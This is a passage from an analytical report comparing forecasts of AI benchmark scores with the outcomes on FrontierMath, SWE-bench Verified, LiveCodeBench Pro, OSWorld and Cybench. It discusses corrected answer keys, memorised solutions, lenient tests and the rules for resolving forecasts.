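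Manifold's traders were similarly optimistic that February. They gave a 59% chance to a best score of at least 50%, and only 12% to the range that proved correct, 40% to 45%. By late October, with two months left, they had become too pessimistic. They gave a 57% chance that the best score would stay below 35%, and had lowered the chance of the correct range to 9%.

They struggled partly because they didn't know whose tests would count. OpenAI had reported 32% for its smaller model o3-mini, using its own scaffold, and one trader complained that this was more than double Epoch AI's figure. Manifold had already used the 32% to settle its first market on the question, whose top range began at 30%. Another trader defended using OpenAI's figure, arguing that a model with a better scaffold is still an AI system and that OpenAI had not used the answer key to choose among its attempts. The survey's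 rules support that view, provided the computing wasn't too expensive, but the eventual resolution used Epoch AI's tests.

The traders had also lost faith just before two strong releases, Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 11 December. If OpenAI had waited until January, the outcome might have been 38%, and the survey's median would have looked slightly too high. A forecast for a fixed day depends on release dates, which even someone who predicts the rate of progress perfectly can't foresee.

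### The correction of June 2026

In October 2025 Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and used 10% as a cautious estimate of the error rate. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's staff then reviewed the problems, and on 12 June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version that addresses errors in 42% of them. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed five in Tiers 1 to 3, which left 295. In Tier 4 it corrected 12 and removed seven, which left 43.

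Errors of this kind mostly lower scores. For instance, one of the published sample problems was worded incorrectly. Several models had correctly answered the problem as written, but the grader used the answer to the problem the author had meant to ask.

Scores on the second version are higher for this reason. GPT-5.2 now scores 67% on Tiers 1 to 3, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*. If GPT-5.2 did produce the 40.7%, its two scores can be used to estimate how much the errors lowered the first. Assuming the errors were spread evenly, about 124 of the 290 scored problems were faulty and 166 were sound. A model that solves 67% of the sound problems gets about 111 points. The 40.7% is equivalent to about 118 points, so only a handful of the faulty problems can have counted in GPT-5.2's favour.

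The table compares the forecasts with both scores. The medians for the two groups are approximate.

| Respondents | Median forecast | Error against 40.7% | Error against 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before o3 | about 10% | about +30 | about +57 |
| After o3 | about 50% | about −10 | about +17 |
| All | 40% | +0.7 | +27 |

The resolution is still valid because the organisers asked about the benchmark as it then existed and settled the question months before the correction. The 40% forecast was an excellent prediction of the number Epoch AI would publish.

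It is harder to say whether the respondents were right about AI's mathematical ability. Every group's forecast was below the corrected score, but the starting scores they worked from contained the same errors. If the faulty problems reduced all scores in the same proportion, o3's 24% would have been about 40% on a sound test, and people who knew that would have given higher forecasts. Those who expected scores to double would have said about 80%, which would again have been too high. The right-hand column therefore exaggerates how much people underestimated the models. The early group was far too low by any of these measures, but whether the late group was too high depends on scoring details it couldn't have known about.

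The correction also makes an earlier forecast by the writer who reviewed the survey for Epoch AI look better. In May 2025 the writer argued that the best score would clearly pass 50% by the end of the year, and that 75% was not an unreasonable guess. About a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level, half at graduate level and a quarter at research level, so a model that could do most of the undergraduate and graduate problems would score near 75%. After the outcome of 40.7%, the writer decided that the forecast had relied too heavily on the difficulty levels and on o3's result. But GPT-5.2 scored 67% on the corrected problems, which is much closer to the original guess. This suggests that the writer's reasoning was probably better than it seemed after the first result, when the answer key's errors had not been corrected.

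In October 2025, Epoch AI found that models had between them solved 57% of the problems at least once, almost exactly the share of Tiers 1 to 3 that later proved sound. The match is partly a coincidence, because a few of the "solved" problems must be faulty. But it suggests that models could already solve most of the problems that had a correct answer stored, even if no single model could do so reliably.

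### The expert panel's forecasts for 2030

LEAP's panellists forecast scores on Tiers 1 to 3 in mid-2025 and expected much slower progress. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert predicted 75% by 2030 and the median member of the public 50%. They treat a score of at least 90% as saturation, the point at which a test stops distinguishing between strong systems, and about 23% of the experts gave a central estimate in that range.

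AI reached 50% in the first half of 2026, when GPT-5.4 Pro did so on the original problems, and 75% in June. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a score of 87% on the corrected Tiers 1 to 3. AI scores passed the median expert's forecast for 2030 within about a year.

Part of that rise came from the correction rather than from progress. The experts had seen scores that understated the models' ability. On the corrected problems, GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 67%, within eight points of the median expert's forecast for five years later.

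LEAP's rules could still turn the experts' forecast into an overprediction, because they refer to the problems as they existed in April 2025, errors included. A model that solved every sound problem and failed every faulty one would score about 57% on that set. To reach 75%, it would need credit for about 50 of the faulty problems, which would mostly mean reproducing other people's mistakes. If the Forecasting Research Institute applies the rule literally in 2030, the outcome could fall short of 75% even if AI has long since mastered the corrected test. It would be wrong to conclude from such a shortfall that the experts had expected too much.

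In July 2025, traders in Manifold's market *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath* gave a 57% chance that AI would reach that score by the end of 2026. They thought 2026 the most likely year, at 41%. At about the same time, the median LEAP expert expected a score of 75% by 2030. Fable 5 reached 80% in June 2026, on the corrected version of the benchmark. The traders had chosen to bet on this particular benchmark and probably followed it closely, whereas LEAP's experts answered questions on topics ranging from electricity to drug discovery.

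### Tier 4 in 2026

For the 2026 survey, AI Digest moved its question to Tier 4, where there was more room for improvement. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the record was 13% in October 2025, when GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems. GPT-5.2 Pro raised it to 31% in January 2026, and GPT-5.4 Pro later raised it to 38%.

Traders on Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31* expected rapid progress from there. In February 2026 they thought the best score at the end of the year would most likely be between 60% and 70%, and they gave a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more. By May they had moved some probability up to the 70% to 80% range, but they still gave a 4% chance to 90% or more.

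Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected problems in June. The best score on Epoch AI's list is now 100%, so Tier 4 is saturated and few of its stored answers can still be wrong.

The question runs until 31 December, so the result is provisional. The rules allow an updated version of Tier 4 if its difficulty is comparable, and they limit the cost of the AI's computing. If the organisers accept the recent scores on both counts, the outcome will fall in the range that traders gave a 4% chance.

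The correction explains some of this. Because 19 of the original 50 problems were faulty, a perfect mathematician might have scored only about 62% on the old version, and traders watching the old scores had no way of knowing that. But Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.2 scored only 32% on the corrected Tier 4. Fable 5, released six months later, scored 56 points higher on the same problems, so most of what the traders missed was real improvement in the models.

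## Two coding benchmarks with errors in opposite directions

Both surveys asked for forecasts on a coding benchmark roughly a year ahead, and AI Digest's respondents guessed too high while LEAP's experts guessed too low. AI Digest's respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 GitHub problems, to reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it reached 80.9%. LEAP's experts expected a best score of 14% in 2026 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of programming-contest problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after their survey closed.

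The errors partly reflect too much optimism among AI Digest's volunteers and too much caution among LEAP's experts. But one forecast was also near the top of its scale and the other near the bottom, and the rules for deciding the two outcomes pushed the errors further apart.

### Why respondents expected about 90% on SWE-bench Verified

The respondents who explained their forecasts gave sensible reasons to expect AI to nearly solve SWE-bench Verified within the year. According to Epoch AI, some argued that its coding tasks suit reasoning models particularly well. Others pointed to the effort companies put into the benchmark. Anthropic often lists it first when announcing a model, and some people are employed to raise the score.

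Some respondents also started from o3's score of about 72% and reasoned from the S-curve that benchmark scores tend to follow. Scores rise slowly while almost every task is too hard, quickly once many tasks come within reach, and slowly again when only the hardest are left. These respondents placed SWE-bench Verified in the steep middle stretch and expected it to saturate soon at around 90%.

Epoch AI's writer thought these arguments were broadly right, and was slightly puzzled that the score didn't end up closer to 90%.

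The signed error was −7.1 percentage points. The gain ratio is 0.78 from a starting score of 55%, 0.73 from 62% and 0.56 from o3's 71.7%, so respondents expected too much progress whichever starting score is used. Still, 127 of the 146 valid 80% intervals (87%) contained the outcome. Jonas Vollmer of the AI Futures Project, who finished tenth of 413 on the survey's leaderboard, also forecast too high a score, which made this his worst question relative to other respondents.

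### The AI 2027 forecast

The AI Futures Project had made a bolder forecast of the same score in its scenario *AI 2027*. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, according to the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). The actual best was 74.5%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The score therefore rose 2.5 points instead of 13, a gain ratio of about 0.2. At the end of the year, the best score was still four points below the 85% forecast for midyear.

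The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, called this progress surprisingly slow and noted that the survey's forecast had also been too high. It helped to run the survey too, so the two errors aren't really independent.

To grade the scenario as a whole, the AI Futures Project estimated a pace for each of its quantitative predictions, where 1 means the world moved as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. It counted only results up to the end of 2025. The overall pace was about 0.65, but this figure depends on the averaging method. The project combined predictions within categories before combining the categories, so that the seven of 15 predictions about computing power would not dominate. A plain average of the 15 is 0.75, and the median is 0.84.

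These averages are a poor guide to benchmark scores because they also cover revenue, company valuations and how much AI speeds up programmers. On METR's time horizon, the scenario's other measure of coding ability, AI was roughly on schedule by one version of the forecast. So the slow rise on SWE-bench Verified may reflect that benchmark more than AI's progress in coding.

### Starting from a score that didn't count

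*AI 2027* and some of the survey's respondents started from 72%, which looks like o3's score of 71.7%. The survey's organisers understood that score to be the best of five attempts. The best score with one attempt per task was 62% at the end of December 2024 and, according to Binksmith and colleagues, 70% in early May 2025. Single-attempt scores were therefore still below the 72% starting point after more than four months.

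This could account for more than half of the survey's error. Going from 71.7% to 88% means eliminating 58% of the remaining failures. If respondents had expected the same percentage reduction in failures from 62%, they would have forecast about 84%, which is three points too high instead of seven. If they had added the same 16 points to 62%, they would have forecast 78%, which is slightly too low. These figures somewhat exaggerate the effect of o3, because not everyone started from its score.

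The recent rate of progress was also misleading. The best valid score rose by seven points in December 2024, or by almost 17 if o3's result counts. Going from 62% to 88% in 2025 would have taken about 2.2 points a month, which must have seemed modest after December's gains, but the score rose by an average of 1.6 points a month.

Slower gains near the ceiling are a weaker explanation, because progress barely slowed during 2025. The best score rose by roughly 1.6 points a month over the first eight months, reaching about 75% in late August, and by about 1.5 points a month over the last four. A slowdown became visible only in 2026. On 23 February, nearly eight weeks after the deadline, the record was still 80.9%, below the survey's 88%.

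Epoch AI also suggested that the shortfall might be due to chance. The choice of tasks can't explain much of it, because a score near 81% on 500 tasks has a standard error of less than two points. The timing of releases might explain a little more. At the 2025 rate of improvement, scores would take four to five months to rise seven points.

### Tests that reject correct fixes

Epoch AI doubted that faulty tasks had held scores down. Earlier analyses had suggested that 5% to 10% of the tasks, or 25 to 50, were faulty. Epoch AI had also run many models on the benchmark, and at least one had solved 87% of the tasks.

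OpenAI then published a much higher estimate. It had created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and keeping 500. In 2026 it re-examined the 138 tasks that o3 did not consistently solve over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of these tasks, about 82, had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for a very capable person or model.

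Each task is based on a problem that a programmer has already fixed. The benchmark uses the tests that the project's programmers wrote for that fix, and older tests that check that nothing else has broken. The model is given a description of the problem but not the tests, and its solution must pass all of them.

In about 49 of the faulty tasks, the tests require details of the original fix that another correct fix would lack. One task is to change pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't named in the description, so a model that gives its function another name fails immediately. In about 26 others, the tests check for things the description doesn't mention. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one fault in a function, but the original fix corrected three, and the tests cover all three. OpenAI often saw models fix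 the described fault and fail on the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3, so it can't be extended to all 500. But the 82 faulty tasks alone are 16% of the benchmark. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that a separate 2026 audit by Wang, Xu and He found mismatches between the problem's description and the code change behind its tests in 13.6% of tasks. The two audits used different definitions, and both produced figures above Epoch AI's range. OpenAI has an interest in how people regard the scores because it sells models that compete on this benchmark, but it was also criticising its own work.

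With 82 faulty tasks, at most 418 of the 500 are sound, or just under 84%. To reach the survey's 88%, or 440 tasks, a model would have had to solve every sound task and at least 22 faulty ones. Epoch AI was therefore right that faults didn't cap the score at 80%, but the faults made 88% far harder to reach than anyone answering the survey could have known.

Models could still score above 84%, because they sometimes pass faulty tasks. Epoch AI's models had together solved 87% of the tasks, which must include at least 17 of the 82 faulty tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

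Those 31 tasks are also evidence that faulty tests were not the only obstacle. No model had scored above 80.9%, or about 404 tasks. If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 in a single run, it solved at most about 373 of the 418 others (89%) and failed at least about 45 tasks for which the tests were not to blame.

On this calculation, the best models at the end of 2025 could solve about nine in ten of the sound tasks, very close to the survey's forecast of 88%. As with the corrected FrontierMath scores, this doesn't make the forecast a success, because the starting scores would have been higher too.

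### Remembered solutions and lenient tests

Other faults in SWE-bench Verified raise scores. The problems and their solutions are public, and companies train models on public code. OpenAI noticed this when GPT-5.2 worked on a task from Django, a tool for building websites. The tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't mention. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1, and its solution included one.

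OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for memorized material about every task, in up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment from the original code word for word. Because the test was designed to extract memorized material, it doesn't show how often models rely on it in ordinary use. GPT-5 also had access to the answers, though OpenAI used a second model to check that it hadn't revealed too much.

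A study by Liang and colleagues, cited in *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), also suggests that memory raised scores on SWE-bench Verified. Models could name the right file up to 76% of the time on the benchmark, but at most 53% of the time on code from outside it. If memory raised the 2025 scores, the respondents overestimated the models' ability to fix unfamiliar code by more than seven points.

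Some tests are also too easy to pass. When OpenAI's reviewers selected the 500 tasks in 2024, they checked whether the tests would reject a correct fix. As *RoboBugBench* (2026) points out, they did not measure how often the tests accept a wrong one. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured this by writing stricter tests. They first added tests for code that the existing tests never ran, then generated plausible but wrong fixes and added tests to catch those. This strengthened the tests for half of the 500 tasks. About one in five of the fixes that had passed now failed, and the leading system on the benchmark's public leaderboard fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

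The official scores are too low on some tasks and too high on others, and there's no simple correction like the one Epoch AI made to FrontierMath. The survey's median forecast of the official score was seven points too high.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro as its successor. In a later audit, *Separating signal from noise*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. Forecasting a year-end score on such a benchmark therefore also means forecasting how many of its tasks can be solved at all.

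### LEAP's forecast for hard contest problems

LEAP's fourth wave, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, included a question on the best score AI would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems. The benchmark takes problems from major programming contests and continually adds new ones, so that models are less likely to have seen the answers. When its creators first tested leading models without outside tools, the best model solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones.

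In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Superforecasters disagreed considerably among themselves, and the most optimistic quarter predicted at least 60% by 2030. Across the whole wave, experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts on most questions, and where they differed, the experts usually expected more progress.

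GPT-5.2 then scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. OpenAI had released the model nine days before the survey closed, but the score came out afterwards. The score reached the median expert's forecast for the end of 2030 about five years early.

The 2026 question stays open until the end of the year, but its outcome can't fall below 33% because it is based on the highest score reached. The 33% result will still count even if the next set of problems is harder and every model scores lower. The signed error is therefore at least +19 points.

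Later results are often given as Elo ratings, which treat each model as a contestant on a scale from about 800 for a novice to about 3,800 for the best humans. The score aggregator Codesota's *LiveCodeBench Pro* listed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2,887 in May 2026, against 2,439 for Gemini 3 Pro. Because a rating covers problems of every difficulty, it can't be converted directly into a percentage on the hard ones. But a gain of almost 450 points makes it quite likely that the year's best score on hard problems will exceed 33%.

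### Five problems out of fifteen

A reader objected in a comment on the institute's article that the relevant set contained only 15 hard problems. GPT-5.2's 33% therefore means it solved five. At the time of the survey, four models shared the lead with one solved problem each, and together they had solved three different problems. By this count, GPT-5.2 added only two problems to what AI could already do, and the reader concluded that AI's abilities had improved less than the scores suggested.

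The small number of problems makes the score imprecise. For five of 15 problems solved, the 95% confidence interval is about 12% to 62%, which just includes the experts' 14%. A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more about one time in 20. A lucky result is more likely than that, because several companies release models every few months and the question counts the best result from any of them on any set. If ten such models had independent results, the chance that at least one would solve five or more would be almost 40%.

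Developers can reduce the effect of luck in any single run by averaging a model's scores over several runs. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a technical report on a smaller language model, gives averages over eight runs on the easy and medium problems in LiveCodeBench Pro's quarterly sets, which hold about 166 problems in all. Repeated runs wouldn't make the hard set reliable, because the result would still depend on which 15 problems happened to be in it.

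Existing models had collectively solved three of the 15 problems, so the jump from 7% to 33% exaggerates how much new ability GPT-5.2 had. But three of 15 is 20%, and the experts' median forecast for 2026 was 14%, or about two problems. A new model often solves most of what the previous leaders could solve between them, and the forecast covered more than a year. Anyone who knew about the three solved problems had good reason to expect a higher score.

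The experts' forecast for 2026 was therefore too low even allowing for the objection. A single system had solved one problem, the experts expected about two, and the result was at least five. But we can't estimate precisely how wrong they were about AI's ability. If the question had used several hundred hard problems, GPT-5.2 might have scored 20% or 45%. The claim that AI reached the 2030 forecast five years early is correct under the question's rules, but it is based on a handful of problems.

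### Comparing the two forecasts

| | SWE-bench Verified | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | AI Digest's volunteers | LEAP's experts |
| Number of tasks | 500 | 15 |
| Best single-attempt score before the forecast year | 62% | 7% at the time of the survey |
| Median forecast, about a year ahead | 88% | 14% |
| Outcome | 80.9% | At least 33% |
| Signed error | −7 | At least +19 |

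A record score can't fall or exceed 100%. AI Digest's median forecast of 88% on SWE-bench Verified could therefore have been at most 12 points too low, but as much as 26 points too high if scores had stayed at 62%. LEAP's median forecast of 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro could have been at most seven points too high, but as much as 86 points too low. Even if both groups had judged the speed of progress equally well, large errors were more likely to be overpredictions on SWE-bench Verified and underpredictions on LiveCodeBench Pro.

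One way to allow for this is to compare the odds of solving a task instead of the percentages. The forecast of 88% means about 7.3 successes for every failure, and the result of 80.9% means about 4.2, so the odds given by AI Digest's respondents were too high by a factor of 1.7. On LiveCodeBench Pro, the forecast was one success for every six failures and the result was one for every two, so the experts' odds were too low by a factor of three. LEAP's error is still larger, although with only 15 problems the comparison is rough.

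The resolution rules increased the difference. AI Digest's limits on attempts and spending could only lower the outcome. LEAP's question counts the best result on any of a series of small problem sets, so luck on any one set can raise the outcome but not lower it. A forecaster who understood this would have forecast a somewhat higher score than they expected the best model to get on a typical set.

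The respondents' general outlook presumably mattered too. Murphy and colleagues report that almost all of the LEAP panel's forecasts fall far short of what the heads of AI companies predict, whereas AI Digest's respondents expected very fast progress. But the AI Digest volunteers who forecast FrontierMath before o3, when the best score was 2%, also gave forecasts that were far too low. Even people who expect very fast progress can badly underestimate the next year's gains when the current score is close to zero.

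## OSWorld: computer-use scores on a test that kept changing

The volunteers who overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified underestimated it on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. Their median forecast for the best score at the end of 2025 was 60%. Epoch AI first gave the outcome as 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%, which doubled the underestimate from 6.3 to 12.6 points. But OSWorld's developers had overhauled the benchmark in July 2025, so the organisers recorded a score on a different version from the one people had forecast.

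### What the tasks ask

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected the 369 tasks in *OSWorld* from forums, tutorials and their own experience. Each task runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer with Ubuntu Linux and programs such as the LibreOffice office suite and the image editor GIMP. The agent reads an instruction, looks at the screen or reads a text description of it, and sends mouse and keyboard commands until it declares the task finished.

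Most OSWorld tasks are simple. In one, the model has to duplicate the last two slides of an open presentation. According to Epoch AI's review of the benchmark, the median task takes six actions, such as clicks or text entries, and only 12% of tasks take more than 20.

When the agent stops, a script checks the state of the machine. If the task was to delete Amazon's cookies, for example, the script looks at the browser's stored cookies. The agent can take any route to the right result. About 8% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, and the agent passes those by recognising that they can't be done.

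Computer science students completed 72.4% of the *OSWorld* tasks, which they hadn't seen before, and took about two minutes on a typical one. The best model in April 2024 completed 12.2%. According to the project page, testers may leave out eight tasks that need a Google Drive account and often fail to start, so many scores are based on 361 tasks.

### Why the outcome changed

When the survey opened, the best score was 24.5%, by an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It worked from screenshots on which software had labelled the buttons and other elements. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 22% from unlabelled screenshots. Binksmith and colleagues reported that by April 2025 the best score had risen about halfway from its starting point to the median forecast.

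Epoch AI noted the change from 66.3% to 72.6% without giving a reason. The new figure exactly matches a result that was already on the official leaderboard before the deadline. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, dates that result to 11 December 2025 and attributes it to Agent S3, an agent from Simular. The organisers had most likely overlooked it. The leaderboard's default view showed only models working alone, which had led at least one trader on Manifold to miss the other entries.

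Agent S3 got this score by trying each task several times, with a component called Behavior Judge comparing the attempts and picking one. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) reports that Agent S3 averaged 62.6% with GPT-5 and a single attempt, that choosing from ten attempts raised this to 69.9%, and that using Claude Opus 4.5 alongside GPT-5 raised it to 72.6%.

The survey's rules excluded scores where the benchmark's own grader picked the best of several attempts. One Manifold trader argued that Agent S3 complied because it chooses a single result to submit without access to the grader. That seems right, but choosing among ten attempts is less useful outside a benchmark, because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone the way a tester resets a virtual machine.

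The limit on computing costs is a more serious difficulty. At $30 an hour, two minutes of human work cost $1, so ten attempts at a typical task would have to cost less than 10 cents each, which isn't much for an agent that may take up to 100 steps per attempt. The organisers evidently decided that the result qualified, but a stricter reading of the limit would have produced a smaller error. The table uses the verified results dated before the end of 2025.

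| Systems counted | Best score | Signed error | Gain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models working alone from the screen | 62.9% | +2.9 | 1.08 |
| Any system with one attempt per task | 67.1% | +7.1 | 1.20 |
| Any system, including those choosing among attempts | 72.6% | +12.6 | 1.35 |

The survey asked about any AI system, so its forecast should be compared with the last row. The forecast was too low in every row, but more than three quarters of the error comes from what developers built around the models.

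Of the respondents' 127 valid 80% intervals, 85.8% were counted as containing the outcome, more than the 80% expected. But Epoch AI's discussion of the OSWorld forecasts still uses a score of 66.3%, and the interval figure may be based on it too. If so, the true share is probably lower, because some intervals likely ended between 66.3% and 72.6%.

The few people who forecast on the public sites did better. On Metaculus, the median was 70.8% when ten people had forecast and 72.3% in June 2025. The last estimate, from 12 people, was 71.9%, only 0.7 points below the outcome of 72.6%. Measured against 66.3%, it would have been 5.6 points too high, nearly as large an error as the survey's in the other direction. In a small Manifold market that closed in February, nine traders gave a 21% chance to the correct range, 70% to 80%, and a 37% chance to a score of 80% or more.

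### Engineering problem or weak eyesight

Epoch AI found two lines of reasoning among respondents who explained their forecasts. Those who gave high forecasts saw OSWorld as an engineering problem that developers would solve with enough time and effort. Those who gave low forecasts thought the tasks required visual skills, which language models tend to lack.

The pessimists had good evidence. Xie and colleagues had found that models struggled to work out from a screenshot exactly where to click, tended to repeat actions, and got confused by unexpected windows. The best model in the original tests used only a text description of the screen.

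Epoch AI's review of the tasks later weakened the pessimists' argument. About 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, a window for typed commands. In another 30%, an agent can replace much of the clicking with typed commands and short Python programs. For example, to fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value from the cell above, an agent can find the file and edit it with a few lines of code instead of working in the spreadsheet program as a person would. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install software for handling spreadsheets even though its scaffold had no tool for running code. Few people seem to have known about these shortcuts when the survey was open.

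Shortcuts can't account for the whole result. Even if Agent S3 solved all of the 45% of tasks where code helps, it would still have needed to solve about half of the remaining 55% to reach 72.6%. Agents without a dedicated way to run code also improved a great deal. In the summer of 2025, the best agent that could write code scored 60.8%, and Agent S2.5, which had no such tool, scored 56.0%. This comparison may understate the value of code, because an agent without the tool can still open a terminal with the mouse and type commands.

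On its own, o3 scored 23.0% with up to 100 steps, slightly below the best score from before the survey. Developers then combined it with Jedi-7B, a small model trained to find the right place on the screen, and the pair scored 51.0%. The pessimists were right about a weakness in general-purpose models, but developers worked around it within a few months, as the optimists had said they could.

This also makes it difficult to say what respondents should have concluded from o3's announcement. Late respondents had a new result to start from on FrontierMath, but the best known OSWorld score was still 24.5%. Binksmith and colleagues chart the OSWorld forecasts from before and after the announcement but don't state the two medians. At least some early respondents were optimistic. Ajeya Cotra, who answered on 13 December 2024, a week before the announcement, later wrote on Planned Obsolescence that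 she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath.

### The overhaul of July 2025

XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that maintains OSWorld, released a repaired version on 28 July 2025. According to the lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), about ten people spent roughly two months dealing with some 300 reported problems.

Many of the problems came from websites that had changed since 2024. One task relied on a speedtest.net feature for exporting results, which the site had removed. Other sites had begun to block automated visitors. XLANG Lab replaced some sites and rewrote the scripts for others.

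Some scripts had also rejected correct work. One task is to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document. An agent can reasonably double-space the empty line between them or leave it alone, so XLANG Lab decided to accept both. It also gave partial credit on some document tasks that had been scored all or nothing.

XLANG Lab said it had mostly changed the checking scripts and had written new instructions only where necessary, but Epoch AI found that the update had affected most of the instructions. By the time of Epoch AI's review, developers had edited another 10% of the instructions. About 10% of the tasks still had serious errors, and about 10% depended on live information from the internet. For example, to check whether an agent has found the cheapest hotel in New York on TripAdvisor, the script looks for particular elements at exact positions in the page's code, so no agent can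 pass if TripAdvisor redesigns the page.

An agent's score could therefore rise or fall without any change in the agent. One Manifold trader compared the scores of the same models on both versions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 26–28% to about 36%. OpenAI's computer-use agent fell from 32.6% to about 31% with 50 steps, and from 36% to about 31% with 100. Different people ran the old and new tests, so these changes also reflect differences in setup.

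### Whether the forecast and the outcome concern the same test

After the overhaul, a trader asked Eli Lifland, who was in charge of resolving the survey's questions, whether scores on the new version should count. Lifland replied that the question should resolve on the score for the original version, as best he could estimate it. He planned to ask the OSWorld team for a score on the old tasks. If they had none, he would use his best guess or cancel the question.

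The recorded outcome is still Agent S3's unadjusted score on the new version. If Agent S3 gained as much from the overhaul as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, it would have scored about 63% to 65% on the original, three to five points above the forecast. If it lost as much as OpenAI's agent did, it would have scored between 74% and 78%, up to 18 points above the forecast.

A lower score on the original seems more likely. Most of the repairs XLANG Lab describes removed obstacles or accepted more correct answers, which should help strong agents most because they can solve more of the repaired tasks. The forecast was probably still too low, but by less than 12.6 points.

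*Checking in on AI-2027*, which compared the scenario *AI 2027* with events, ran into the same problem. It first used scores from the new version to check a forecast about the original, then acknowledged the difference but argued that the two versions were interchangeable for practical purposes. That is hard to accept when one model's score rose by eight points or more between versions and another's fell. Treating the versions as interchangeable may be reasonable for judging whether AI was roughly on schedule, but an eight-point difference matters for the survey, whose error was only about 13 points.

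The human baseline has a similar weakness. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* reports that Agent S3 surpassed human performance, with a score of 72.6% against the students' 72.36%, a difference of less than one task out of 361. The students had also worked on the original tasks, some of which had broken scripts or unclear instructions, and would presumably have scored higher on the repaired version. So there was no good evidence at the end of 2025 that AI had overtaken them.

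### Scores in 2026

By the summer of 2026, AI agents' lead over the students was much larger. *SCALECUA* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had only drawn level with them, at 72.7%. But on 1 August, Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% in a single attempt per task, without a dedicated tool for running code. A week earlier, an agent from the company Intelligence Indeed had scored 90.2% with such a tool. Even if the repairs had added ten points to both scores, they would still be above the students'.

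If about 10% of the tasks are still faulty, 90% is close to the highest score an agent can earn by doing the work correctly. A few more points may be possible because some scripts are too lenient. In one task, the agent must zoom out "a little bit" on a spreadsheet, but the script accepts any reduction, even one that makes the text unreadable.

People who expected OSWorld to saturate quickly were off by much less than a year. The best verified score passed 80% on 20 April 2026, less than four months after the survey's deadline, and 90% on 25 July, less than seven months after it. The first model to pass 80%, H Company's Holo3, was specialised and worked from the screen alone. This again supports the view that developers could solve the problem with enough effort, including the part that depended on visual skill.

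XLANG Lab released a harder test, OSWorld 2.0, in June 2026. The accompanying paper, *OSWorld2.0*, argued that existing benchmarks were too short and simple to reveal the limits of the best agents. The new test has 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each, compared with two minutes on the original. Epoch AI treats it as a separate benchmark and counts a task as solved only if the agent passes every checkpoint. A low score on OSWorld 2.0 would therefore not be evidence against forecasts that agents would master the original.

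## Cybench and RE-Bench: the largest miss and one of the smallest

AI Digest's respondents made their largest error on Cybench, a benchmark of professional cybersecurity tasks. Their median forecast for the best score at the end of 2025 was 62%, and the outcome was 82%. On RE-Bench, a machine-learning benchmark where a score of 1 matches an expert's solution, they forecast 1.1 and the outcome was 1.13. Each outcome came from a company's test of its own model, so it depended on what that company chose to run and publish.

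### How Cybench works

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) contains 40 tasks from four security competitions held between 2022 and 2024. The organisers hide a piece of text, called a flag, in each task, and teams race to find it. An AI agent receives a task description and some files, types commands on a Linux computer, and submits the flag if it finds it.

The survey counted only unguided scores, for which the agent earns one point for finding the flag without hints and nothing for partial progress. Zhang and colleagues also tested models with each task broken into steps. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 10% of the tasks unguided but completed almost 47% of the steps. The questions about each step also served as hints, so the second figure overstates what the model could do unaided. Still, models often got part of the way through tasks on which they scored zero.

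The fastest human team needed two minutes for the easiest task and almost 25 hours for the hardest. In the original tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best unguided score, 17.5%, and no model solved a task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes.

### Starting scores and the size of the error

The signed error on Cybench was +20 points. The gain ratio was 1.7 from the survey's starting score of 35%, or 2.2 from the 45% that o1 had already reached. But the 45% comes from US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British AI safety institutes, which gave o1 ten attempts at each task and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. With one attempt, o1 averaged 35%, the same as the survey's starting score.

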